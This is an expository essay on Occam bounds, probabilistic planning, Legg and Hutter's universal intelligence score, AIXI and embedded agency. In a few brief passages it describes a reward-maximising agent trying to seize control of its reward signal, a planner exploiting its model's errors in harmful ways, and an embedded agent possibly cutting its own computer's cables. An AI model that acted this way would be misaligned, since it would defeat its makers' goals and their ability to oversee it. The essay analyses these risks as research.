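Learning theorists call this an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. It holds whatever the examples are about, and the program doesn't have to be the true rule or work the same way internally. A program can't pass by storing the answers in a table, because 69,800 yes-or-no labels generally take 69,800 bits to store. Reducing the risk *δ* from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 900 more examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, so programs of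 a million bits need about 69 million examples.

The bound gives the amount of data but not a way to find the program. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, so the 69,800 examples would be of little use without a clever search. The solver would do that search.

Real observations also contain mistakes, so there may be no short program that fits all of them. Goldberg and colleagues describe a version called agnostic learning, which aims to predict almost as well as the best program in the set. The solver would then look for the program with the fewest mismatches. The calculation is similar, with 1/(2*ε*<sup>2</sup>) in place of 1/*ε* and ln(2/*δ*) in place of ln(1/*δ*). For 1,000-bit programs, about 3.5 million examples are enough to measure every program's error rate to within one percentage point, again with 99% confidence.

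### Whether the smallest program overfits

Participants in the 2011 thread argued about this while discussing the smallest circuit that outputs a table of stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. (A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, so a computer can compute its output in time proportional to the number of gates.) One participant could not see how an overfitted circuit would help anyone. A circuit overfits if it reproduces accidental details of the data and so predicts badly.

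The reply was that the smallest circuit would not be overfitted. Given the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and a hundred more, the solver would find the formula that generates them. Writing out all 108 numbers takes about 4,000 bits, and a program that keeps adding the last two numbers is much shorter. The sceptic answered that the remark had been about stock prices and the other examples. Another comment called the Fibonacci case special because we know it has a simple explanation, but added that the shortest description of stock prices would use any regularity in them.

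The Occam bound supports each side in different cases, depending on how small the smallest program is compared with the data. If the data are random bits, the smallest program that prints them is usually about as long as the data, and it predicts nothing.

Stock prices may be closer to random bits than to Fibonacci numbers. Suppose a rule correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall on 52% of days. Recording an event to which a model gives probability *q* takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits, so the rule reduces the bits needed to record each day from 1 to about 0.9988 on average. Over 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, it saves less than 6 bits. Almost any rule takes more than 6 bits to write down, so the shortest description of the data would leave this one out. If the rule held independently for a thousand shares, it would save nearly 5,800 bits, and the solver might find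 it. The comment that the shortest description would use "any regularity at all" is therefore too strong, because a regularity has to save more bits than it takes to describe.

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove a limit on wrong predictions that doesn't require independent examples. Their predictor reads a sequence of bits. At each point it takes the smallest circuit that computes every bit already read from that bit's position, and uses that circuit to predict the next bit. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the smallest circuit that fits must grow by at least one gate. A sequence that a 500-gate circuit can produce therefore leads to at most 500 wrong predictions, even if it is a million bits long. The weakness of this limit is that it leaves out ties, where equally small circuits may predict different values for the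 next bit. Wyeth and Sturtivant count ties separately, and their general limit on the number of ties is much looser.

### Where the guarantee fails

Another comment in the thread was that if several traders had such a solver, the historical regularities would disappear. Traders who act on a pattern change the prices, so new prices no longer come from the same source as the old ones. Any agent that learns in order to act runs this risk, because its actions can change the source of its data.

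For example, suppose a machine learns from the records of a hospital where doctors gave a certain drug only to the sickest patients. A short program that predicts death for most people who took the drug may fit the records very well. It will also be right about future records if the doctors keep prescribing the same way. But if the machine uses the program to decide who gets the drug, it will withhold a drug that may have been helping. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Aaronson (2011) discusses PAC learning and its drawbacks together with the philosophers' problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies expecting new cases to be like old ones. The Occam bound assumes that they are, and this assumption fails when the learner's actions change the cases.

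Theorists have made progress on the narrower problem of learning from examples that depend on each other. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees one situation at a time, predicts its label, and is then given the correct label. The situations may depend on one another in any way, as long as some program can generate them within a time limit. They describe a single algorithm whose share of wrong predictions shrinks towards zero for every such process, without being told which process it is. How fast the share shrinks depends on the process's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates it within the time limit.

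Their algorithm needs a subroutine that finds a rule fitting the labelled examples, which a 3-SAT solver could provide. Even then, the algorithm's running time can grow like *T*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *T* is the number of rounds and *d* measures the variety of the possible rules. For 1,000-bit programs, *d* can be as large as 1,000. Voitovych and colleagues also have a much faster method for learners that can generate random continuations of what they have seen so far. For their all-purpose simulator, generating these continuations is hard if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. A fast 3-SAT algorithm would remove this obstacle because it could invert all such functions.

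That would not solve the problem for the hospital machine or the traders. Voitovych and colleagues assume that the rule for the labels is fixed in advance and that the situations do not react to the learner's predictions. They compare this to a fixed property of the world. This assumption is reasonable for tomorrow's weather, but it fails for a market that responds to the learner's trades.

The learning query also fails if no program of at most *N* bits fits the observations, which leaves the machine without a model. It is better to let the model treat part of the data as random. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes the best model as the one that minimises the sum of its description length and a measure of how far its probabilities are from those of the source. In neural networks, he says, the number of adjustable weights largely determines the description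 length, and training is meant to reduce the gap between the probabilities.

Fortnow's main theorem is about the output of cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Fortnow proves that the best efficiently computable model of such strings gives almost equal probability to every possible string, as if they were truly random. If 3-SAT had a fast algorithm, no such generator could exist, because the learning query would find a short program that contains the seed.

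If cryptography is secure, then, no efficient learning method can be as powerful as the learning query. Fortnow notes that a process which always found the best model would break encryption, and Goldberg and colleagues likewise expect the most general learning problems to be intractable. But machines don't seem to need such a solver in order to learn. Fortnow observes that many of the benefits people expected from P = NP are arriving while cryptography stays intact. This suggests that much of what people want machines to learn has a pattern that is easier to find than an encryption key.

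Other rules are short but slow, like Shannon's procedure for perfect chess. If the machine observed positions labelled "White can force a win", the learning query would never return that procedure, because it takes more than *K* steps. The solver could return only a faster rule that fits the labels, if there is one. Wyeth and Sturtivant similarly point out that a short program that runs for a long time may correspond only to an enormous circuit, because the circuit has to lay out every step of the run. A participant in the thread asked how much worse prediction with these limits would be than induction over all programs, which no computer can carry out, but nobody there had an answer.

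### Planning when actions can fail

If the effect of every action is certain, the planning query is the same kind of bounded search that found the switch presses for the two lamps. Uncertain effects make planning harder, because even checking a plan becomes difficult. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk give the example of building a sand castle in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998). Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't.

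The plan "dig, dig, build" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A better plan stops digging once there is a moat, and builds after at most three digging attempts. It succeeds with probability 0.46875 and needs only 1.75 digging attempts on average. A plan with a loop can keep trying until the castle stands, which eventually happens with probability 1.

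These sums are easy because the beach has only four possible states. With 100 yes-or-no facts there would be 2<sup>100</sup> states, and nobody knows a quick way to calculate such probabilities exactly in every case. To see why, suppose we toss a coin for each of the ten variables in the lamp formula from the previous section. Two of the 1,024 possible results satisfy all 22 clauses, so the probability of satisfying them is 2/1,024. A 3-SAT solver can show that this probability is above zero, but to calculate it we have to count the solutions. For any formula, we can describe a plan whose first action tosses the coins and whose second succeeds if the clauses hold. Calculating a plan's exact chance of success is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

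PP is the class of problems that are like deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Littman and colleagues prove that checking a short plan without loops is PP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PP. Finding such a plan is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, the class of problems a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation. In a version of the lamp problem with unreliable switches, the solver would choose the presses and chance would decide which switches worked. A plan would pass if, say, most of the possible chance events left both lamps on.

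Checking a short plan with loops is PSPACE-complete, and so is finding one. PSPACE is the larger class that contains planning without a step limit. Both problems are this hard even if no action ever fails, because a few lines of instructions with a loop can run for a billion steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Nobody has shown that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for all of PP, let alone PSPACE.

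The post that opened the 2011 thread wrongly listed exact inference in general Bayesian networks among the NP problems that a 3-SAT solver would handle. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a table of its probabilities given the values of certain others. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the values of others. The ten coins and a variable for "all 22 clauses hold" can be written as such a network, and exact inference in it would count the formula's solutions. Deciding whether a probability is above zero is in NP, but calculating it exactly is a counting problem.

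### Why approximate answers are usually enough

A machine choosing an action rarely needs to know whether its chance of success is 0.5 or 0.5000001. For plans with a manageable number of steps, a 3-SAT solver can avoid much of the difficulty by computing approximate answers.

One method is to settle the chance events in advance. The machine draws many random futures, each a list of coin tosses that decides every chance event the plan might meet. The solver then searches for a plan that reaches *A* in at least a share *p* of these futures. Each future is fully determined, so this is an ordinary bounded test. The calculation for noisy observations applies again, with plans in place of programs. For 1,000-bit plans, about 3.5 million futures are enough to measure every plan's success rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Plans may contain loops as long as the owner limits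 how many steps they run.

Simulating random histories works badly when the machine has to take account of an improbable observation. Suppose it has to estimate the probability of a leak given the current readings of fifty instruments. It could simulate millions of histories without ever producing that exact combination of readings. The probability is the number of coin-toss lists that lead to both the readings and a leak, divided by the number that lead to the readings, and approximate counts are enough to estimate it.

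Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 how a computer could make such counts if it could solve NP problems quickly. One version adds random conditions to a formula, such as requiring an odd number of the variables in a randomly chosen set to be true. Each condition removes about half of the solutions. If the formula still has solutions after about 60 conditions but none after a few more, it originally had roughly 2<sup>60</sup> solutions.

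The computer can improve this crude estimate by making 100 copies of the formula, each with its own variables, and treating them as one large formula. If the original has *s* solutions, the large one has *s*<sup>100</sup>. If the estimate for the large formula is wrong by a factor of 16, the hundredth root of that estimate gives *s* to within about 3%, because the hundredth root of 16 is about 1.03.

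### Why an algorithm is worth more than an oracle

The methods described so far need only a sealed oracle for 3-SAT, because they submit formulas and use the answers. An algorithm can do more, because its code can be included in the test that a solution must pass. Suppose we want a plan that works whatever a rival does in response. Checking a plan means searching for a reply that defeats it, which is itself a 3-SAT problem. A fast algorithm makes this check quick, so the whole check, including the algorithm's own code, is an ordinary program that finishes within a bounded number of steps. Cook's construction can turn that program into a formula, which the algorithm can then solve to find a plan. This is impossible with an oracle, because the construction has to describe every step of the check, and a sealed oracle's steps are hidden.

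The same trick lets a machine search for the plan with the best estimated probability given its observations, because the test can also include Stockmeyer's method. We can repeat the trick, for example to find a plan that allows for the rival's reply, our answer to that reply, and the rival's next reply. But each level makes the formula larger. If the solver takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps on a formula of size *n*, and we ignore the steps needed for translation, the second level takes about *n*<sup>4</sup> steps, the third *n*<sup>8</sup> and the tenth *n*<sup>1,024</sup>. Such an algorithm therefore helps with a few levels of reply and counter-reply, but not with a full game of chess, where every move adds another level.

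### What the planner does with the learner's mistakes

Even if the solver answers both queries well, combining the answers can cause problems. The Occam bound covers situations that come from the same source as the data, but the planner finds its own by searching for actions that lead to *A* according to the model. Some of these actions may fall in the 1% of cases where the model is wrong.

Suppose a factory's managers have never run a certain press without coolant. A program learned from the factory's records might wrongly predict that doing so would triple production. The learning query doesn't penalize this mistake, because no record contradicts it. A planner that searches all possible action sequences for high production is then likely to find one that runs the press without coolant.

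The machine could learn from the broken press by adding the result to its observations and running the learning query again. It could also experiment before relying on a prediction. The participant who proposed the two queries thought the design would need only a slight addition to choose useful experiments. Learning this way may be enough if mistakes do little harm and the machine can make many of them, but it doesn't help if the first mistake is very harmful. These changes still don't require anyone to define intelligence.

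The proposal therefore answers the objection that a 3-SAT solver could not help build an AI until someone had defined intelligence. The solver's owner could use the observations to test a model, and the model to test a plan. For many tasks with enough data and manageable limits, the result would act like an intelligence in the thread's sense. But the planning query also contains *A*, which does not come from the observations, so someone still has to find a function that describes what the owner wants. The participant who proposed the queries claimed only that a solver would make an unfriendly AI easy to build, and agreed that a friendly one would still be difficult.

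## Defining intelligence as a score to maximise

If a solver's owner wants an intelligent program but has no particular outcome *A* in mind, they could score each candidate program by how well it achieves many different goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines such a score. It condenses definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then gives each part of that sentence a mathematical meaning and calls the resulting score universal intelligence.

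### Agents, environments and rewards

In each cycle of Legg and Hutter's model, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. Their example is a game with two coins. The action is a guess at the number of heads, the observation is the number that comes up, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, and an agent can find this out by keeping count.

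Formally, an agent is a rule *π* that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule *μ* that does the same for the next observation and reward. The rules describe only behaviour, so the agent could be a program, a rat or a person.

Many agents don't understand language, so people give them goals through rewards instead of instructions, as they do when training dogs. A reward can stand for winning a game or solving a puzzle. The agent always aims to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so whoever writes the environment also sets the goal.

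We still need a way to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The quick agent is ahead after 100 cycles, with about 90 to the explorer's 36, but behind after 1,000, with about 900 to 936. If later rewards count for less, the discount rate determines which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't require choosing a rate, so they allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, and it lies between 0 and 1.

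They also required every environment to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. This still includes games of chance and, as far as anyone knows, the physical world.

### Why shorter programs count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. People who answer 10 are applying Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing.

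Legg and Hutter measured the simplicity of an environment *μ* by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*μ*), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language, so the definition requires a reference machine, a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) chosen in advance.

The weights come from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose we feed the reference machine random bits, one coin toss at a time. A given program of *n* bits then turns up with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Solomonoff's prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string *x*:

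*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*p*)</sup>

The sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of *p*. To predict the bit after *x*, we compare *M*(*x*0) with *M*(*x*1). If the shortest program for one continuation is 20 bits long and the shortest for the other is 50 bits, the first starts with about a billion times the weight of the second. But every program has some weight, so enough evidence can give any of them the largest share. If a program can generate the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity.

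Legg and Hutter weighted environments in the same way. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

An agent's score is the sum of the total rewards it can expect in all computable environments, with each total halved once for every bit in the environment's shortest description. No program for the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 either.

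Deep Blue scores very low by this definition. It plays chess very well, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Suppose another agent only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. It scores higher than Deep Blue, because that much learning is enough to earn reward in many simple environments.

A high score doesn't require success in every case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Anyone who says "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds an intelligent player will keep saying "Yes", but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who says "No" survives by luck. The shooting takes extra bits to describe, so this game has less weight in the score than the plain version, in which "Yes" is always right.

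### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. The specialist gets full reward in environment 1 and nothing elsewhere, while the generalist does fairly well in environment 1 and perfectly in the other two. The table gives the length of each environment's shortest program on two reference machines.

| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Weight | Bits on machine 2 | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
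|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/64 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

On machine 1, the specialist scores 1/4 = 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.228, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. On machine 2, the specialist scores 0.0625 and the generalist scores 0.6/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5375.

The agents behave identically in both cases, and no environment's description length changes by more than 4 bits. Such a limit exists for any two universal machines, because each can run the other's programs using a translator of fixed length. But each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, and a translator between real programming languages can take thousands of bits.

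### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had introduced AIXI seven years before he and Legg published their score, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory, which says how to act once the probabilities are known. Let *a*(*t*) be the action in cycle *t*, *e*(*t*) the observation and reward that follow, *r*(*t*) the reward alone, and *m* the last cycle that counts. AIXI chooses

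*a*(*t*) = arg max<sub>*a*(*t*)</sub> Σ<sub>*e*(*t*)</sub> … max<sub>*a*(*m*)</sub> Σ<sub>*e*(*m*)</sub> [*r*(*t*) + … + *r*(*m*)] Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup>

The last sum runs over every program *q* that makes the reference machine output *e*(1) … *e*(*m*) in response to the actions *a*(1) … *a*(*m*). The equation is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible future, the agent finds all the programs that reproduce everything observed so far and also lead to that future. It adds up their weights and multiplies the sum by the reward in that future. In doing this for all possible futures, it assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step given what it has seen by then. It then chooses the current action that leads to the highest total.

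For example, suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one. Under both programs, going left earns 0.05 per cycle. Going right earns nothing under the 10-bit program and 0.1 per cycle under the 13-bit program. If one cycle remains, AIXI goes left, because it expects 0.05 there and only about 0.011 on the right. If ten cycles remain, always going left earns 0.5. Going right once shows which program is correct, and AIXI can then choose the better direction for the other nine cycles, earning a total of 0.45 if the 10-bit program is correct or 1.0 if the 13-bit program is. The expected total is 8/9 × 0.45 + 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.511, so AIXI tries going right without needing a separate rule for exploration.

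An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward when the environment is drawn at random from the prior. AIXI maximises this expectation using the same prior weights, so it has the highest possible score. No agent, including AIXI, can get the highest reward in every environment. Suppose the three environments in the toy case each allow one choice, made before any observation. Environment 1 gives a reward of 1 for going left, and the other two give 1 for going right. With machine 1's weights, going left scores 0.25 and going right scores about 0.078, so the best agent goes left and fails in the other two environments.

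This makes AIXI a formal model of intelligence that, like Shannon's chess procedure, ignores limits on computing power. Legg and Hutter replaced the undefined word "intelligent" with a definite mathematical quantity. However, their model assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, as a player is from a chessboard.

### What a bad reference machine can do

Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions to Solomonoff's method, because the predictor receives the right answer after each prediction and can correct itself. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that another action would have been better. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this problem can be.

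Leike and Hutter constructed what they call a dogmatic prior. It is built from any policy that a program can carry out, such as always going left, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but never rewards it again once it deviates. They call this going to hell. They mix the hell environment with the ordinary prior so that, with *ε* = 0.01, hell has about 99% of the weight. An agent that deviates can then expect a reward of at most 0.0099, so AIXI keeps going left whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that hell doesn't exist, because everything it sees while going left fits both hypotheses equally well. The mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as a universal prior, and some reference machine produces it.

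In another construction, for an agent that lives for *m* cycles, the machine uses the first *m* bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Those bits are random, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so AIXI may take any action.

With the dogmatic prior, any computable policy, including "always go left", can achieve a universal intelligence score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable reference machine. AIXI, built for one machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the score is "entirely subjective". They also corrected Legg and Hutter's 2007 report of proofs that AIXI becomes optimal in every environment where a general agent can. Without assumptions about the reference machine, they wrote, AIXI is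 not guaranteed to succeed even in every bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts.

Defenders of the score reply that such machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter themselves call the scrambling machine, whose shortest program has more than *m* bits, unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that rankings can change with the machine, and proposed allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice between simple machines to have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But nobody has proved this or found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring a short translator to or from some standard machine, but points out that someone then has to choose the standard machine.

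Leike and Hutter mention that adding a separate drive to explore can reduce the damage to AIXI's behaviour. This would help an agent that starts with a bad prior, but the score would still depend on the machine. For someone searching for a high score, this dependence is less damaging than the word "subjective" suggests, because the score is a definite number once they fix a machine. But their choice of machine is then part of their definition of intelligence, and they have to defend it like any other part.

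### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the appeal to Occam's razor itself. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that justifications of Occam's razor in learning theory don't assume that the truth is simple. The Occam bound in the previous section, for example, holds whether or not the true rule is short.

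Kolmogorov complexity is precise only once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the bad priors support Dominitz and Manski's charge of vagueness. Their other point is harder to defend, because any weighting of infinitely many environments with a finite total must give almost all of them tiny weights. If we list the environments by description length, the weights must shrink towards zero as the descriptions grow. This doesn't show that the weights should halve with each extra bit, or that they describe how likely each environment is.

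Dominitz and Manski prefer to start without weights and discard only dominated actions, those for which some other action does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. This works when the list of possible environments is short. But Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated when the list includes all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards exactly the actions in which the policy differs from the rival. Judging agents by their worst case doesn't separate them either, because some environments never reward any agent. People therefore have to choose either weights or a narrower set of environments to get a general score.

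### Whether a search could optimise the score

No computer can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no computer can calculate *K* in general. Some uncomputable quantities are still limit computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any useful ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, and they prove that AIXI in its standard form is not.

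One reason is that two actions, say left and right, may have exactly the same value. A program that approximates both values may rank left slightly ahead, then right, then left again, forever. Either action would be fine, but the program can't determine that they are tied. Accepting any action whose value is within some small *ε* of the best removes this problem. With this change and an adjusted formula for the value of a policy, Leike and Hutter obtained a version of AIXI that is limit computable. An oracle for the halting problem would be enough to compute it, but a 3-SAT solver would not, because the difficulty lies in programs that may run forever.

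If the agent has a limited lifetime, so that only the first *m* cycles count, there are finitely many policies to choose from. Leike and Hutter point out that the best one is computable, since it is a finite table. But no single procedure can find it for every *m*, because comparing the tables requires the values that no computer can calculate.

Hutter's 2000 paper also contains a version of AIXI with limits on resources, now known as AIXItl. In every cycle it runs all programs of at most *l* bits for *t* steps each and takes the output of the best one. Deciding which is best is hard because a program can overestimate the reward its action will earn. AIXItl therefore chooses only among programs for which it has found a proof that they never do so. It performs at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

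Each cycle takes about 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* steps, not counting the search for proofs. For programs of only 100 bits that run for a billion steps each, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years to choose one action.

We can also limit the score itself. Suppose we fix a reference machine, count only environments with programs of at most 20 bits, and run each for 100 cycles, allowing the environment and the agent 1,000 machine steps each per cycle. There are about two million such programs, so an ordinary computer could calculate an agent's score in a few minutes. With programs of up to 60 bits, the calculation would take about 15 million years, but we can estimate the score by sampling. We generate the environments' programs by tossing coins, so that shorter programs turn up more often in proportion to their weights, and then average the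 agent's rewards.

This gives a 3-SAT solver something to search for. About 3.5 million sampled environments are enough to compare all 1,000-bit agents, just as 3.5 million simulated futures were enough for 1,000-bit plans. The test takes about 700 billion machine steps, so the formula would be enormous, but it would be finite and contain no undefined words. The claim that nobody can write a test for intelligence is therefore too strong.

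Complicated environments barely affect the score. If the shortest description of chess takes 500 bits, the difference between perfect and hopeless chess changes the score by at most about 3 × 10<sup>−151</sup>. Millions of sampled environments would almost certainly not include chess. The solver would find an agent that does well in simple environments, and this agent would play chess well only if its methods carried over. For chess to affect the score noticeably, we would need to choose a reference machine with a short program for it, and that choice would determine which abilities count.

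Legg and Hutter would also say that a score with time limits measures something other than intelligence. Omohundro included limited resources in his definition, but they consider this either superfluous or wrong. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate and important goal for AI research. But anyone running a search has to impose limits anyway, and must then decide whether the limited score is close enough to the original.

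### Attempts to approximate AIXI and the score

Joel Veness and colleagues presented a program called MC-AIXI-CTW in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) and *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). It replaces the set of all programs with prediction trees, which predict the next bit of the agent's experience from a limited number of recent bits. Like AIXI, it averages the predictions of all its models, giving larger models less weight.

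The program uses one large tree instead of going through the possible trees one by one. Each node stores a probability for the bits seen in its context. This is the average of the probability the node would give as the end of a branch and the product of the probabilities stored in the two nodes below. With a depth of 6 there are about 210 billion possible trees, but the program only updates seven nodes for each new bit. To plan, it simulates random futures, running more simulations for promising actions, instead of computing AIXI's full alternation of maxima and sums.

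MC-AIXI-CTW learned several small games from its rewards alone, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. It came close to optimal play in most of the smaller ones. These results show that the design can work, but its models cannot express most of the patterns that a short program could.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned the score into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs in a very small programming language, runs the agent in the environments these programs describe, and averages its rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW scored higher than simpler learning agents, which scored higher than an agent that acted at random. Most researchers would have expected this order, so the test passed a basic check, though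 only for one reference machine and a handful of weak agents.

### How researchers use the definition now

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses universal intelligence to describe a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, with AIXI at the end. It says this use is not literal, and it doesn't calculate the score for any system. Its working definitions instead compare machines with people. Human-level AI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

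Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind AIXI has not been the main force behind modern AI. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text resembles an approximation to Solomonoff's method, but call the arguments for this incomplete. They note that researchers often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, because a translator between machines has a fixed length, but concede that the choice may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The data would then partly serve the function of the reference machine, and whoever selected the data would influence which environments the system handled well.

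*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards that AIXI maximises with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter would like users to be able to specify the goal directly, partly for safety, because an agent that maximises a reward signal may try to take control of the signal instead of doing what its makers wanted to encourage. They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly, because otherwise there may be no best policy.

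Generalising from rewards to utility functions exposes the question of how to value an interaction that ends. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output after a while, and nobody can filter them all out. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction each time and otherwise earns 2. The reward in cycle *t* is multiplied by 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. If the end means death, with no reward afterwards, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the end as ignorance about what comes next, and assuming the worst. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The observations don't settle which interpretation is right, so whoever specifies the agent has to choose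 one along with the utility function.

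## Defining intelligence for a machine inside its own environment

In the model behind AIXI and the universal intelligence score, the agent and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of this agent to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change how they think. A real AI system is more like a character in the game. Its program runs on a chip in the same world as everything it acts on, so a power cut can stop it and an engineer can change it. Researchers call such a system an embedded agent.

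### What goes wrong at the boundary

Suppose AIXI controls a robot in a workshop that also contains the computer running AIXI. When AIXI evaluates the action of cutting one of that computer's cables, its equation still assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. The programs in its prior describe only how the environment responds to actions, so none of them can describe a change to the rule that chooses those actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, conclude that neither AIXI nor its resource-limited version, AIXItl, can predict changes to its own code, even in principle.

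This much follows from the definition, but it is less certain that the robot would cut the cable. Some programs in the prior ignore all actions after a certain event, or stop producing output, and to an agent outside the world this looks much like the destruction of its computer. If the robot had watched similar computers fail, AIXI might give those programs a lot of weight. Orseau and Ring say only that an agent which doesn't recognise the danger "may tend toward highly risky behaviors". Their claim rests on an informal argument about which short programs fit a typical history, not on a theorem.

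However, AIXI's prior provably leaves out any world that contains AIXI, because it covers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. If two copies of AIXI play poker, neither one's hypotheses include a correct model of its opponent, so the usual guarantees about learning don't apply. For a real computer, the problem is size. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory cannot have a different internal state for every state of a 1,001-bit world, let alone of a world that includes the machine. It can still use a rough model, so this limit alone doesn't show that it would act badly.

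An environment that can read an agent's code can treat that agent differently from all others. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all such environments, even in the long run.

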